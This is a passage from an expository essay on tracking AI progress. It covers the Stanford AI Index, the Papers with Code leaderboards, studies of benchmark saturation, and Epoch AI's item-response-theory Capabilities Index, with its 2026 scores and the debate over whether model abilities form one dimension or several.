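
Labour economists have mostly used the measure to sort jobs before looking for effects in other data. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) studied online job advertisements and used the earlier version as one of three measures of which tasks suited current AI. Using several was sensible because each relies on its own set of human judgements. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) used AIOE to identify the most and least exposed workers, then looked for signs that AI was disrupting employment.

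These uses don't require an up-to-date record of AI performance, because the scores depend on which abilities a job needs and how people think AI relates to those abilities. *Benchmarking the Future of Work* (Gulati, 2025) returned to the original idea of building the measure from AI progress. Its index links trends on current benchmarks for language, reasoning and vision to the 52 human abilities, and those abilities to occupations. Unlike AIOE, this kind of index can change as AI improves, but someone has to keep collecting the benchmark scores.

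## Large collections of results after 2017

A few people found and entered the scores in EFF's notebook. Later collections were larger and divided the work differently. A team at Stanford's AI Index picks a limited number of benchmarks for a regular report. Papers with Code let anyone add a result and used software to find more in published papers. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself.

### The AI Index

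The AI Index began in 2017 as an offshoot of AI100, a long-term Stanford study of AI. AI100 already reviewed the field periodically, but its director wanted more frequent measurements. Yoav Shoham, the computer scientist who conceived the index, made the "flying blind" remark in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* and promised "a fact-based measuring stick" for progress. The index's steering committee included Jack Clark of OpenAI, who had gathered some of the measurements in EFF's notebook. EFF also supplied data to the index.

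The index tracked at least 18 measures. Some were test scores, but many counted activity, such as papers published, students enrolled, startups founded and jobs advertised. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) calls the activity counts the "how much" of the field and the test results the "how good". A separate chapter compared AI with people. By then computers had beaten the best human players at chess and Go and were close to human scores in image and speech recognition, though Shoham added that they still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old.

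The 2026 edition, the ninth, puts 11 benchmarks on one chart, from ImageNet in 2012 to recent tests of programming and computer use. For each year, the team expresses the best model's score as a percentage of the human score. Unlike the human-normalised scores for Atari games, this percentage doesn't subtract what a system would get by chance. On a test with four choices per question where people get 80% right, random guessing gets 25%, which would appear on the chart as 31% of human performance.

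The highest possible value also varies from test to test. A perfect model reaches 105% on the chart if people score 95%, but 154% if they score 65%. The chart is more useful for seeing when models passed people on each test than for judging how far ahead they are or comparing the slopes of two lines.

According to Stanford HAI, by 2025 the best models had matched or passed people on ImageNet, MMLU and SuperGLUE, a test of English understanding. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair jobs, they went from about 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100% in one year. The share of jobs completed was lower, and the same chapter puts it at about 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, accuracy rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of people. Robots succeeded at 89.4% of the tasks in a simulated test but at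 only 12% of real household tasks.

The report relies heavily on Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings similar to Elo. In early 2023 OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, so OpenAI's would win about 76% of comparisons between them. By March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so the highest-rated of the four would beat the lowest only about 53% of the time.

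Stanford HAI also converts these gaps to percentages, and reports that the best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%. This percentage has no clear meaning, because Elo ratings have no natural zero. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, the lead would still be 39 points, but the percentage would rise to 8.4%. In either case, the American model would win about 56% of comparisons.

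The Stanford HAI report also says that error rates in widely used benchmarks run as high as 42%, the figure for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The figures come from researchers who developed a way to flag suspicious questions for experts to review. But the chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If the label has its usual meaning, the researchers found 21 bad questions among the 50 they flagged in GSM8K, and the error rate for the whole test could be far lower.

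### Six measurement problems

In October 2019 the AI Index brought more than 150 people to Stanford to discuss how to measure AI. From over 40 talks, Mishra and colleagues drew six problems:

1. **Defining AI.** Organisations that define AI differently can't easily combine their counts of AI companies, jobs or investments.
2. **Measuring technical progress.** A better score on one dataset may come from fitting that dataset too closely. Researchers also want to know how much data and computation a system needs and how well it copes with unfamiliar conditions.
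3. **Using publication data.** Counts of papers and citations show who is active in the field, but they depend on which papers count as AI.
4. **Measuring economic effects.** Statistical agencies don't regularly collect data on much of what companies put into AI, such as skills and management practices.
5. **Measuring effects on society.** Little structured data exists on where people use AI for public benefit, or on its effects on human rights.
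6. **Measuring the risks of AI in use.** Surveillance, fake news and autonomous weapons all lack good measures, and governments keep much of the information about weapons secret.

Only the second problem is directly about benchmark scores. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher, told the workshop that claims of human-level performance on language tasks always refer to a score on a narrow test, and that such comparisons often underestimate what people can do. His caveats apply to the AI Index's own chart.

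Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming proposed dividing credit among programs by the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each program adds over every possible order of arrival. Suppose an older program solves 90 of 100 problems and a newer one solves only 60, but those 60 include the 10 that the older program can't solve. The newer program would lose an ordinary contest and be left out of a record of best scores, even though the two together solve all 100 problems. Under Kotthoff's method, the older program adds 90 problems if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets 65, and the newer program gets 35. Kotthoff also has a version for tracking progress over time that counts only the order in which the programs actually appeared, which gives them 90 and 10.

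### Papers with Code

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine learning papers to their code and to tables of results, called leaderboards. Each leaderboard covered one combination of task, dataset and metric, such as image classification on ImageNet by accuracy. Robert Stojnic, the head of the company Atlas ML, created the site. In February 2019 it had more than 500 leaderboards, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). Stojnic put the number at over 2,500 in his talk for the Stanford workshop that autumn. By July 2022 the site held results for all 3,765 vision and language benchmarks mapped by Ott and colleagues.

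Software collected the papers and matched them with code, but people still did most of the work of entering scores. Stojnic asked the workshop whether a program could eventually read papers and update the leaderboards automatically. This is harder than copying numbers because a results table may contain the paper's new score, scores copied from rivals, and scores for versions of the system with a part removed. The program has to tell these apart and match the new score to the right dataset and metric.

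Kardas, Czapla and colleagues (2020) described AxCell, a program that extracted results from tables in papers. One component learned to recognise the different parts of a table, which helped other components extract the results. AxCell performed much better than earlier programs, and the team, which included Stojnic, judged it good enough for semi-automatic use.

Ott and colleagues estimated how much Papers with Code missed. They picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. In a sample of 365 of the citing papers, 14 reported a new best score, which implies about 291 such papers in all. The site listed new best scores from 95 of these, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share it captured could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

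When a record is missing, progress appears to come later than it did, and the next record entered looks like a bigger leap. The distortion may be smaller than the estimate suggests, because an earlier analysis that Ott and colleagues cite found that most of the omitted papers had few citations.

The entries also needed cleaning. Ott and colleagues found that contributors had used 87 of the site's approximately 750 metrics inconsistently, with higher numbers meaning better results on some benchmarks and worse results on others. Anyone who charted these metrics without checking could have mistaken an improvement for a decline.

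Papers with Code joined Facebook in December 2019, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020), and remained free to use. Meta, Facebook's parent company, closed it in July 2025. The data is still publicly available, according to a guide to alternatives from Coursera, an online education company.

No single site has taken over all the functions of Papers with Code. Its old web address now leads to Trending Papers, a page on the AI platform Hugging Face that lists popular papers with links to their code but doesn't continue the leaderboards. CodeSOTA's *Papers With Code alternative* (2026) offers new leaderboards and recommends the frozen archive for older results. The public store that Batzner and colleagues built collects results on thousands of benchmarks and can record the test conditions, which Papers with Code's leaderboards often lacked.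 But a shared format doesn't ensure that anyone will add the results from papers published since July 2025.

### What researchers learned from the leaderboards

Papers with Code made it possible to study benchmarks in bulk. Ott and colleagues sorted its vision and language results into 947 tasks. For each year, they recorded whether a benchmark was new, had a new best score, had no new best score, or had received its last result.

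The number of benchmarks grew from 2013 and rose especially fast in 2017 and 2018. In 2020, the busiest year, 1,100 vision benchmarks and 432 language benchmarks received at least one new result. From 2019 on, many language benchmarks across all kinds of task had no new record. The number that seemed abandoned was highest in 2021, but some of those may have received new results after the data ended.

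A minority of datasets got much of the attention. Among language datasets that first appeared on the site in 2018, the most popular 22% accounted for as many papers as the other 78%. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of how machine learning researchers used datasets between 2015 and 2020, also found that research was increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. Language research was an exception, with more new datasets than average.

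Ott and colleagues then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 that hardly anyone had used. Seven of the popular datasets had come with a leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones had. Popular datasets were also more likely to come from a leading company or university and to be usable for several tasks. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no clear difference. The sample is small, and leaderboards may reflect popularity as much as cause it, since creators who expect many users have more reason to build one. The team advised creators to set up their leaderboards directly on Papers with Code, but leaderboards there stopped working three years later.

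Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, used the same site to study who sets records. They traced the papers behind about 2,000 results on 25 popular benchmarks and grouped the researchers and institutions into communities, using more than shared authorship to link them. Communities were more likely to improve on the best score if they kept at a benchmark for a long time, combined several institutions, or mixed universities with companies. The European Commission's summary, AI Watch's *AI research* (2021), adds that communities had a better chance if they included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook.

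Persistent groups may set more records partly because they submit more results. Large companies also have more computing power, so the findings don't show that collaboration itself produces better methods. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that the results may not apply beyond the popular benchmarks they chose. The findings still matter for reading trend lines, because progress on a benchmark can stall when a few persistent groups lose interest in it.

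### How fast benchmarks saturate

Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives two different accounts of how long AI tests stay useful. The highlights of the technical chapter describe tests "intended to be challenging for years" that models saturated within months. Later in the chapter, Stanford HAI writes that harder tests often stay useful for "only a few years". Both can be true of different tests, but neither is a measured average.

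AI improved quickly on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions designed to be hard for AI, the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. Finding out how typical this is would require many benchmarks with known start dates.

Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in nearly half of their 60 language benchmarks. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference is small and not statistically significant, which suggests that many benchmarks saturate early, if they saturate at all, and that the rest can last for years. But the study compared benchmarks of different ages at one point in time and didn't follow any of them from launch to saturation. Newer benchmarks may also be harder, or may face stronger models from launch.

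The sample may also misrepresent benchmarks in general. Most of the benchmarks the team took from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, so the sample probably missed tests that companies had quickly dropped. Many of the leaderboards were out of date, which could hide saturation if newer models had since reached similar scores at the top.

Ott and colleagues' earlier evidence has a different weakness. About a third of their curves levelled off early, but they measured each benchmark against its own best result, so a benchmark stuck at 40% accuracy looks the same as one stuck at 99%.

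Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks to see what makes a benchmark last. They found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, but only 4 of the 60 were private, so they could have missed even a large benefit from secret questions, which many people expect to help because models can't memorise them. Asking for written answers instead of multiple choice also made no clear difference, and those two groups were of similar size. Benchmarks that experts had put together seemed to hold up better than others of about the same age.

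They also recommend larger tests, which had lower saturation in their data. Part of that result comes from their formula, which gives more weight to the same gap in scores when a test has more questions. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the saturation index is 0.95 on a test of 400 questions and 0.78 on a test of 10,000. Adding questions makes it easier to tell close models apart but doesn't make the questions harder, so the best models can still get close to the maximum score on a large test.

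### From papers to company announcements

Papers with Code suited a time when researchers published their results in papers and compared them with earlier results. Companies now announce many of the most important results in press releases and blog posts. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, but 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% in only one release.

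About 146 of the 231 benchmarks therefore couldn't be used to compare two companies' announcements, and about 89 couldn't even be used to track one company's progress between releases. Only a few tests were in wide use, including GPQA Diamond, the programming test LiveCodeBench, and AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different abilities, depending on what they wanted to emphasise. A collection copied from their announcements contains only the scores they chose to publish.

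The co-chairs of the AI Index wrote in their introduction to the 2026 report, published by Stanford HAI, that leading labs were disclosing less and that independent tests didn't always confirm developers' results.

### Epoch AI's benchmarking hub

Epoch AI launched its benchmarking hub in November 2024 and rebuilt it three months later, partly because some other databases were rarely updated or no longer maintained (*A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub*, 2025). Epoch AI prioritizes the leading companies' new models but also covers older and smaller ones so that people can study trends. It aims to add many results on the day a model comes out.

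When Epoch AI runs a test itself, it gives every model the same questions through Inspect, free testing software from the British government. It runs most models several times on each test, typically 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and publishes the average with a margin of error. For most of these tests, anyone can open a log that shows the model's answer to each question and how the software scored it. Epoch AI also publishes the instructions it gave the models.

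This removes several errors that come with copied scores. Differences between two models' scores no longer come from one company using a more helpful prompt or leaving out some of the questions. Readers don't have to guess whether a score is an average or the best of many attempts. If a score looks wrong, they can use the log to check whether the model or the test was at fault, which they couldn't do with a table of scores alone. For example, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing would earn 25%, because it often didn't write its answers in the required format.

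Independent tests can also introduce new errors. Most testers reach a model over the internet, through its developer or another company that hosts it, and the connection can affect the score. When Epoch AI tried several hosts, some cut answers short, and one ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points lower on one test through the standard interface than through its own, so an outside tester using the standard one would have badly underrated it. Epoch AI normally fixes such errors before it publishes a score, but this takes time and money, especially with new models.

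Copying developers' scores on GPQA Diamond would usually have introduced little error, because most of them agree closely with independent runs. When Epoch AI checked seven developers' scores for their best models, six were higher than its own, but the average difference was about 1 percentage point. The setup matters much more on tests such as SWE-bench Verified.

Even a carefully run test gives unreliable results if its questions contain errors. In the first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own mathematics benchmark, 43% of the questions in the three easier tiers and 40% of those in the hardest had errors. Epoch AI has since produced a second version and rescales scores from the first when it uses them.

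The hub still depends on others for most of its data. Of the 59 benchmarks behind the ECI, Epoch AI runs only 13 itself, counting old and new versions separately. Another 32 come from outside leaderboards and 14 from developers' reports. Many of the outside tests would be too expensive for Epoch AI to run. The developer-reported tests are mostly older ones, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so the earlier part of the record probably relies more on copied scores than the recent part. Epoch AI also can't test models that developers keep for internal use.

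### Who pays for upkeep

| Collection | Active | Who did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | 2017 to the present | Staff and outside data suppliers | AI100, Stanford and companies |
| EFF's notebook | 2017 | Staff and outside contributors | EFF, with a grant for broader AI policy work |
| Papers with Code | By early 2019 to July 2025 | Volunteers, staff and software | Atlas ML, then Facebook |
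| Ott and colleagues' map | One study, 2022 | University researchers | Austrian and European Union grants |
| Epoch AI's hub | November 2024 to the present | Staff and outside leaderboards | Mainly philanthropic grants and donations |

The map by Ott and colleagues grew out of "Web of AI", a project with a 2020 grant from netidee, an Austrian programme for internet projects. The team could finish its study and deposit the data online, but such grants usually pay for work with an end date, not for someone to add the next year's results. EFF hoped volunteers would keep its own collection up to date, but they didn't.

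Papers with Code closed even though it had volunteers and its owner, Meta, could easily have afforded to keep it running. The closure probably had more to do with priorities than with a lack of money. A company gains little from maintaining a neutral record of everyone's results, and volunteers can't keep the website online by themselves once the company loses interest.

The AI Index has lasted the longest of these collections, perhaps partly because it is a periodic report. Each edition is a finished product that sponsors can put their names to and newspapers can cover. Compiling other people's scores for it is also cheaper than running tests on every new model.

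Money from the AI industry brings conflicts of interest. Google and Microsoft helped to fund the first AI Index, and by 2019 its sponsors included OpenAI. All three make AI systems of the kind the index compares. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, on which Epoch AI tests models from OpenAI and its rivals. This doesn't show that anyone changed a score, but readers needed to know about the funding because independence from developers is one of the main reasons to trust Epoch AI's results over a company's own.

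Independent testing also costs more to keep up than copying published results, because each new model has to be tested. The cost rises as benchmarks move from short questions to long tasks with many steps. When models saturate a benchmark, someone also has to find or build a harder one.

When a collection closes but its data remains open, other people can continue from the last entry, much as EFF did with Grace's figures. This works only as long as someone still runs new models on the old tests. Papers with Code's data survives, and Epoch AI lets anyone download and reuse its data.

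## Joining short-lived benchmarks into one scale

Even a well-kept collection of results consists mostly of short series. FrontierMath is too hard to distinguish between early language models, while older tests are too easy to distinguish between recent ones. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading from 2019. Measuring a trend over more than a few years therefore requires joining such tests together, usually by using models with scores on more than one of them.

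### Item response theory

Schools have the same problem with exams. If two students sit different papers, their marks don't show who is better, because one paper may have been harder. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, on one scale. Its basic formula is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

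Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The slope, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% for someone one unit above the difficulty and 88% for someone two units above.

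This is the log-odds scale again, since the log-odds of success equal a(θ − b). It is also the Elo formula with a question in place of the opponent. Ho and colleagues compare it to giving chess puzzles their own Elo ratings.

To use the formula for whole benchmarks, one treats each benchmark as a single question and its score as the chance of success. Suppose three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, took two benchmarks, Meadow and Ridge. (All five are invented.)

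| Model | Meadow | Ridge | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, 2019 | 27% | Not tested | −1 |
| Birch, 2022 | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| Cedar, 2025 | Not tested | 73% | 5 |

We assume for now that both slopes are 1, and set Meadow's difficulty to 0. Ash scored 27% on Meadow, so its ability is one unit below Meadow's difficulty, at −1. Birch scored 88% on Meadow, so its ability is two units above, at 2. Birch scored only 12% on Ridge, so Ridge's difficulty is two units above Birch's ability, at 4. Cedar scored 73% on Ridge, so its ability is one unit above Ridge's difficulty, at 5.

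Ash and Cedar never took the same test, but they are now six units apart on one scale. The formula predicts that Ash would have scored about 0.7% on Ridge and Cedar about 99.3% on Meadow, so neither test alone could have measured the distance between them.

Without Birch, Ash and Cedar can't be compared. Ash is still one unit below Meadow and Cedar one unit above Ridge, but nothing connects the two benchmarks. The scores fit perfectly whether Ridge is four units harder than Meadow, which would put Cedar six units ahead of Ash, or three units easier, which would put Cedar one unit behind.

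With a single link, one misleading score can also distort the scale. Suppose Birch got 5% on Ridge instead of 12% because it often wrote its answers in the wrong format. Ridge would then seem almost one unit harder, and Cedar and every other model tested only on Ridge would move up by the same amount.

One linking model isn't enough to determine the slope either. If Ridge's slope is 0.5 instead of 1, the same four scores put Ridge at 6 and Cedar at 8. A second model that took both tests would help. If it scored 95% on Meadow, it should score about 26% on Ridge with a slope of 1 and about 18% with a slope of 0.5. Real scores are noisy, so it takes many overlapping models to estimate the numbers well.

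### The Rosetta Stone paper

In 2025, Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores because these would have added little overlap.

Item response theory normally works with the answers to individual questions. Because these are often unavailable, Ho and colleagues used only each model's average score on each benchmark. This let them include many more benchmarks, but it also means that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding any new information.

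The fitting starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program predicts all the scores, then repeatedly adjusts these values to reduce the sum of the squared errors. A mild penalty discourages extreme values. The program doesn't use release dates or computing power, so a rising trend in the results can't come from an assumption that newer or larger models are better.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The zero point and unit of a temperature scale are also a matter of choice, which is why Celsius and Fahrenheit can both be right. Ho and colleagues fixed their scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

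On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These correspond to expected WinoGrande scores of 83%, 89% and 93%. The best models' ability has risen by about 0.55 units a year since 2023.

When Ho and colleagues added the sparse data from before 2023, they estimated a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though many users had found the first gain more impressive. The second may have felt smaller because so many notable models came out in between, or the estimate for GPT-3 may be poor because few scores exist for it.

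### How well the method holds up

Ho and colleagues varied most of their choices to test their results. Using another benchmark as the anchor made little difference. They also dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, which gave a median gain of 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55. The individual estimates ranged from about 0.43 to 0.64.

They also replaced the S-shaped curves with straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%. Both versions accounted for about 87% of the variation in scores, so the data don't favour either shape. But the choice affects how much credit a model gets for gains near the top of a test. Going from 95% to 99% counts about ten times as much as going from 50% to 54% with S-curves, and the same with straight lines.

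Ho and colleagues also checked the scale against data that wasn't used to fit it. They related the abilities of some models to their time horizons, then used that relationship to predict the horizons of the others. The abilities explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. Some of this agreement is expected, because newer models tend to do better on both measures.

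Developers may also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. To check, the team compared nine recent benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with ten on which they had not. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equal to two to three months of progress at the average rate. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few benchmarks the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Publishing a score is also only a rough sign that a company trained for that benchmark.

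The method is weakest where scores are close to 0% or 100%. With a slope of 1, a model's expected score is 0.7% on a benchmark five units too hard for it and 0.03% on a benchmark eight units too hard. A score of zero fits both almost equally well. Ho and colleagues therefore think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well.

Multiple-choice tests cause a similar problem at the bottom of the score range. If a model gets 25% by guessing, the basic formula would place it only 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty, however weak it really is. Faulty questions distort the top of the range because they keep even a perfect model below 100%.

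### From the paper to the index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Google DeepMind paid for the research behind the paper, but the index belongs to Epoch AI alone, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The code for the index is public.

The ECI scale has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the paper those models were 0.84 units apart, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 ECI points. Converting the paper's scores to ECI points shows how stable they have been. GPT-4's score of 1.60 converts to 125.0, and its ECI in September 2026 was 126.2. For o3 the figures are 146.7 and 147.1. All the notable models listed in the paper were within 2.5 points of their later scores, even though Epoch AI had since added many models and benchmarks. Scores seem to be stable for models with plenty of data.

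Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It also includes older, easier tests, which help place weaker models. It leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The index drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven more in July.

Each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests machine-learning programming on unusual data, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21, so a model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. This makes ARC-AGI better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML stays useful over a longer stretch of progress.

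The slopes also affect how much each test counts. For a model near 145, an ARC-AGI score carries roughly seven times as much information as a WeirdML score, if both are equally noisy. For a model at 162, the two scores carry about the same amount, because that model should get about 97% on ARC-AGI, where the curve is nearly flat. Nobody sets these weights by hand, and they change as models improve.

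### Scores in September 2026

The table lists the four highest-scoring models in data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, then the best model from each of four other developers and two older models for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
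| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | August 2026 | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | August 2026 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
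| LLaMA-65B | Meta | February 2023 | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |

The top four are too close to rank with any confidence. The 1.4 points between first and fourth correspond to about 3 percentage points on a test like WeirdML, for models near its difficulty. Overlapping intervals alone don't prove that the order is unknown, because some errors shift several models' scores together. For example, if the index overestimates the difficulty of a test that all four took, all four will score too high, but their order may still be right.

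Uncertainty of this size can also change which model appears to have led the index, and for how long. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led for roughly a year, longer than any model since. In the September data, Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 by only 0.3 points. A slightly different estimate would have kept GPT-4 in the lead until the next version of GPT-4 Turbo in April. Either way, GPT-4 led for far longer than o1, which had the next longest lead at a little over three months.

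### Changes of method

Every update recalculates all the scores together, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. In an earlier Epoch AI table, whose newest model came out in May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 156.1. By September, Gemini had 154.6 and GPT-5.4 had 156.5. Anyone charting the index should therefore take all the scores from one version rather than add new scores to an old table.

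Many models let users choose how long the model reasons before it answers. According to the technology news site Aigazine, Epoch AI used to score each of these settings separately but now gives each model one score, based on its best results. This makes comparisons simpler but slightly favours models tested in many settings. If five settings are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the highest of the five scores will on average be about 3.5 points too high.

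Epoch AI has also changed how it calculates margins of error. For its September analysis, it fitted the index to 500 resampled versions of the data and measured how much the results varied. It now describes a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible abilities and difficulties and gives more weight to the combinations that better explain the scores. A model's ECI is the average of its plausible values, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

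The Bayesian version allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others and assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If scores around 50% on a test are typically off by 10 points, those around 95% should be off by only about 4. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because more extreme scores give little information about where it belongs on the scale.

The two anchor models have no margin of error because their scores are fixed by definition. Every other interval describes a model's position relative to them. In the earlier table, however, GPT-5 had an interval from 146.4 to 157.6 around its score of exactly 150. Between the two tables, GPT-5.5 Pro's interval shrank from 11.7 points to 5.9, while that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 grew from 6.6 to 8.3. Better data could explain the narrower interval but hardly the wider one, so at least part of the difference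 probably comes from the new way of anchoring the scale.

### The case for one dimension

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it can't represent a model that is good at programming and bad at geometry. This limitation matters less because scores mostly rise together, even across different kinds of benchmark. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds and 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind. The median correlation between ECI and its benchmarks was 0.90, though the lowest was 0.46.

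These figures make the index look somewhat better than it is, partly because it is built from the same scores and the models span several years. Epoch AI says Fiction.LiveBench, for which it had results only from models released since December 2024, could disagree more with other tests. Correlations among models released within a few months of each other would be better evidence, but there is little data for that.

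Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the question with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first sum, or component, accounted for about half the variation. Its main benchmarks all had similar positive weights, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like an overall average.

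Most of the components making up the other half were no larger than those in random data. The exception was the second, which was borderline. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative ones to tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component was called "Claudiness".

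The analysis filled in many missing scores with estimates from similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. But Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern without estimating any missing scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better at software repair than its overall ability predicted, and several Claude models did worse at guessing where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to show the reverse.

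### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look almost the same in both worlds.

The difference matters to anyone who extends the trend. In the deep world, a rising index suggests that models are also improving at tasks nobody has tested. In the contingent world, models improve only at what developers work on, so the index could keep rising while untested abilities do not improve. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. A new test of something developers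 had never trained for would be more informative, but outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

Other analyses of language models have found different numbers of abilities. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found only one. The number depends partly on which models and tests go into the analysis. If every model in a sample is equally bad at drawing, for example, drawing won't show up as a separate ability.

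### Four abilities instead of one

Adding people to the sample makes a single scale much harder to defend. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles but little better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ranking can fit both sets of scores.

In August 2026 researchers outside Epoch AI built a Bayesian version of the index with four abilities, and included several groups of people as test takers. In its general form, the formula becomes

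$$\text{expected score} = g + (1-g)\,\sigma\big(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 + a_3\theta_3 + a_4\theta_4 - b\big)$$

The four values of θ are a test taker's abilities, and each value of a is how much the benchmark depends on the corresponding ability. The score from guessing is g, which is 0.25 when each question has four options. Suppose, ignoring guessing, that a person has an ability of 3 at puzzles and −1 at science, and a model has −1 at puzzles and 3 at science. On a test with a difficulty of 1 that depends only on puzzle ability, the person gets 88% and the model 12%. On an equivalent science test, the scores are reversed.

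The researchers named their four abilities after the tests that depended on them most:

- **Fluid intelligence** covers abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI.
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning** covers tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath.
- **Agentic capabilities** cover long pieces of work, such as software repair.
- **Legacy question answering** covers older tests that are now mostly saturated.

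This version predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one ability. That is good evidence against a single scale for people and models together, but weaker evidence that models alone need four abilities, since some of the gain may come from fitting the human scores.

The four abilities are less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test taker and benchmark had a score, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added two assumptions. They assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently on agentic work.

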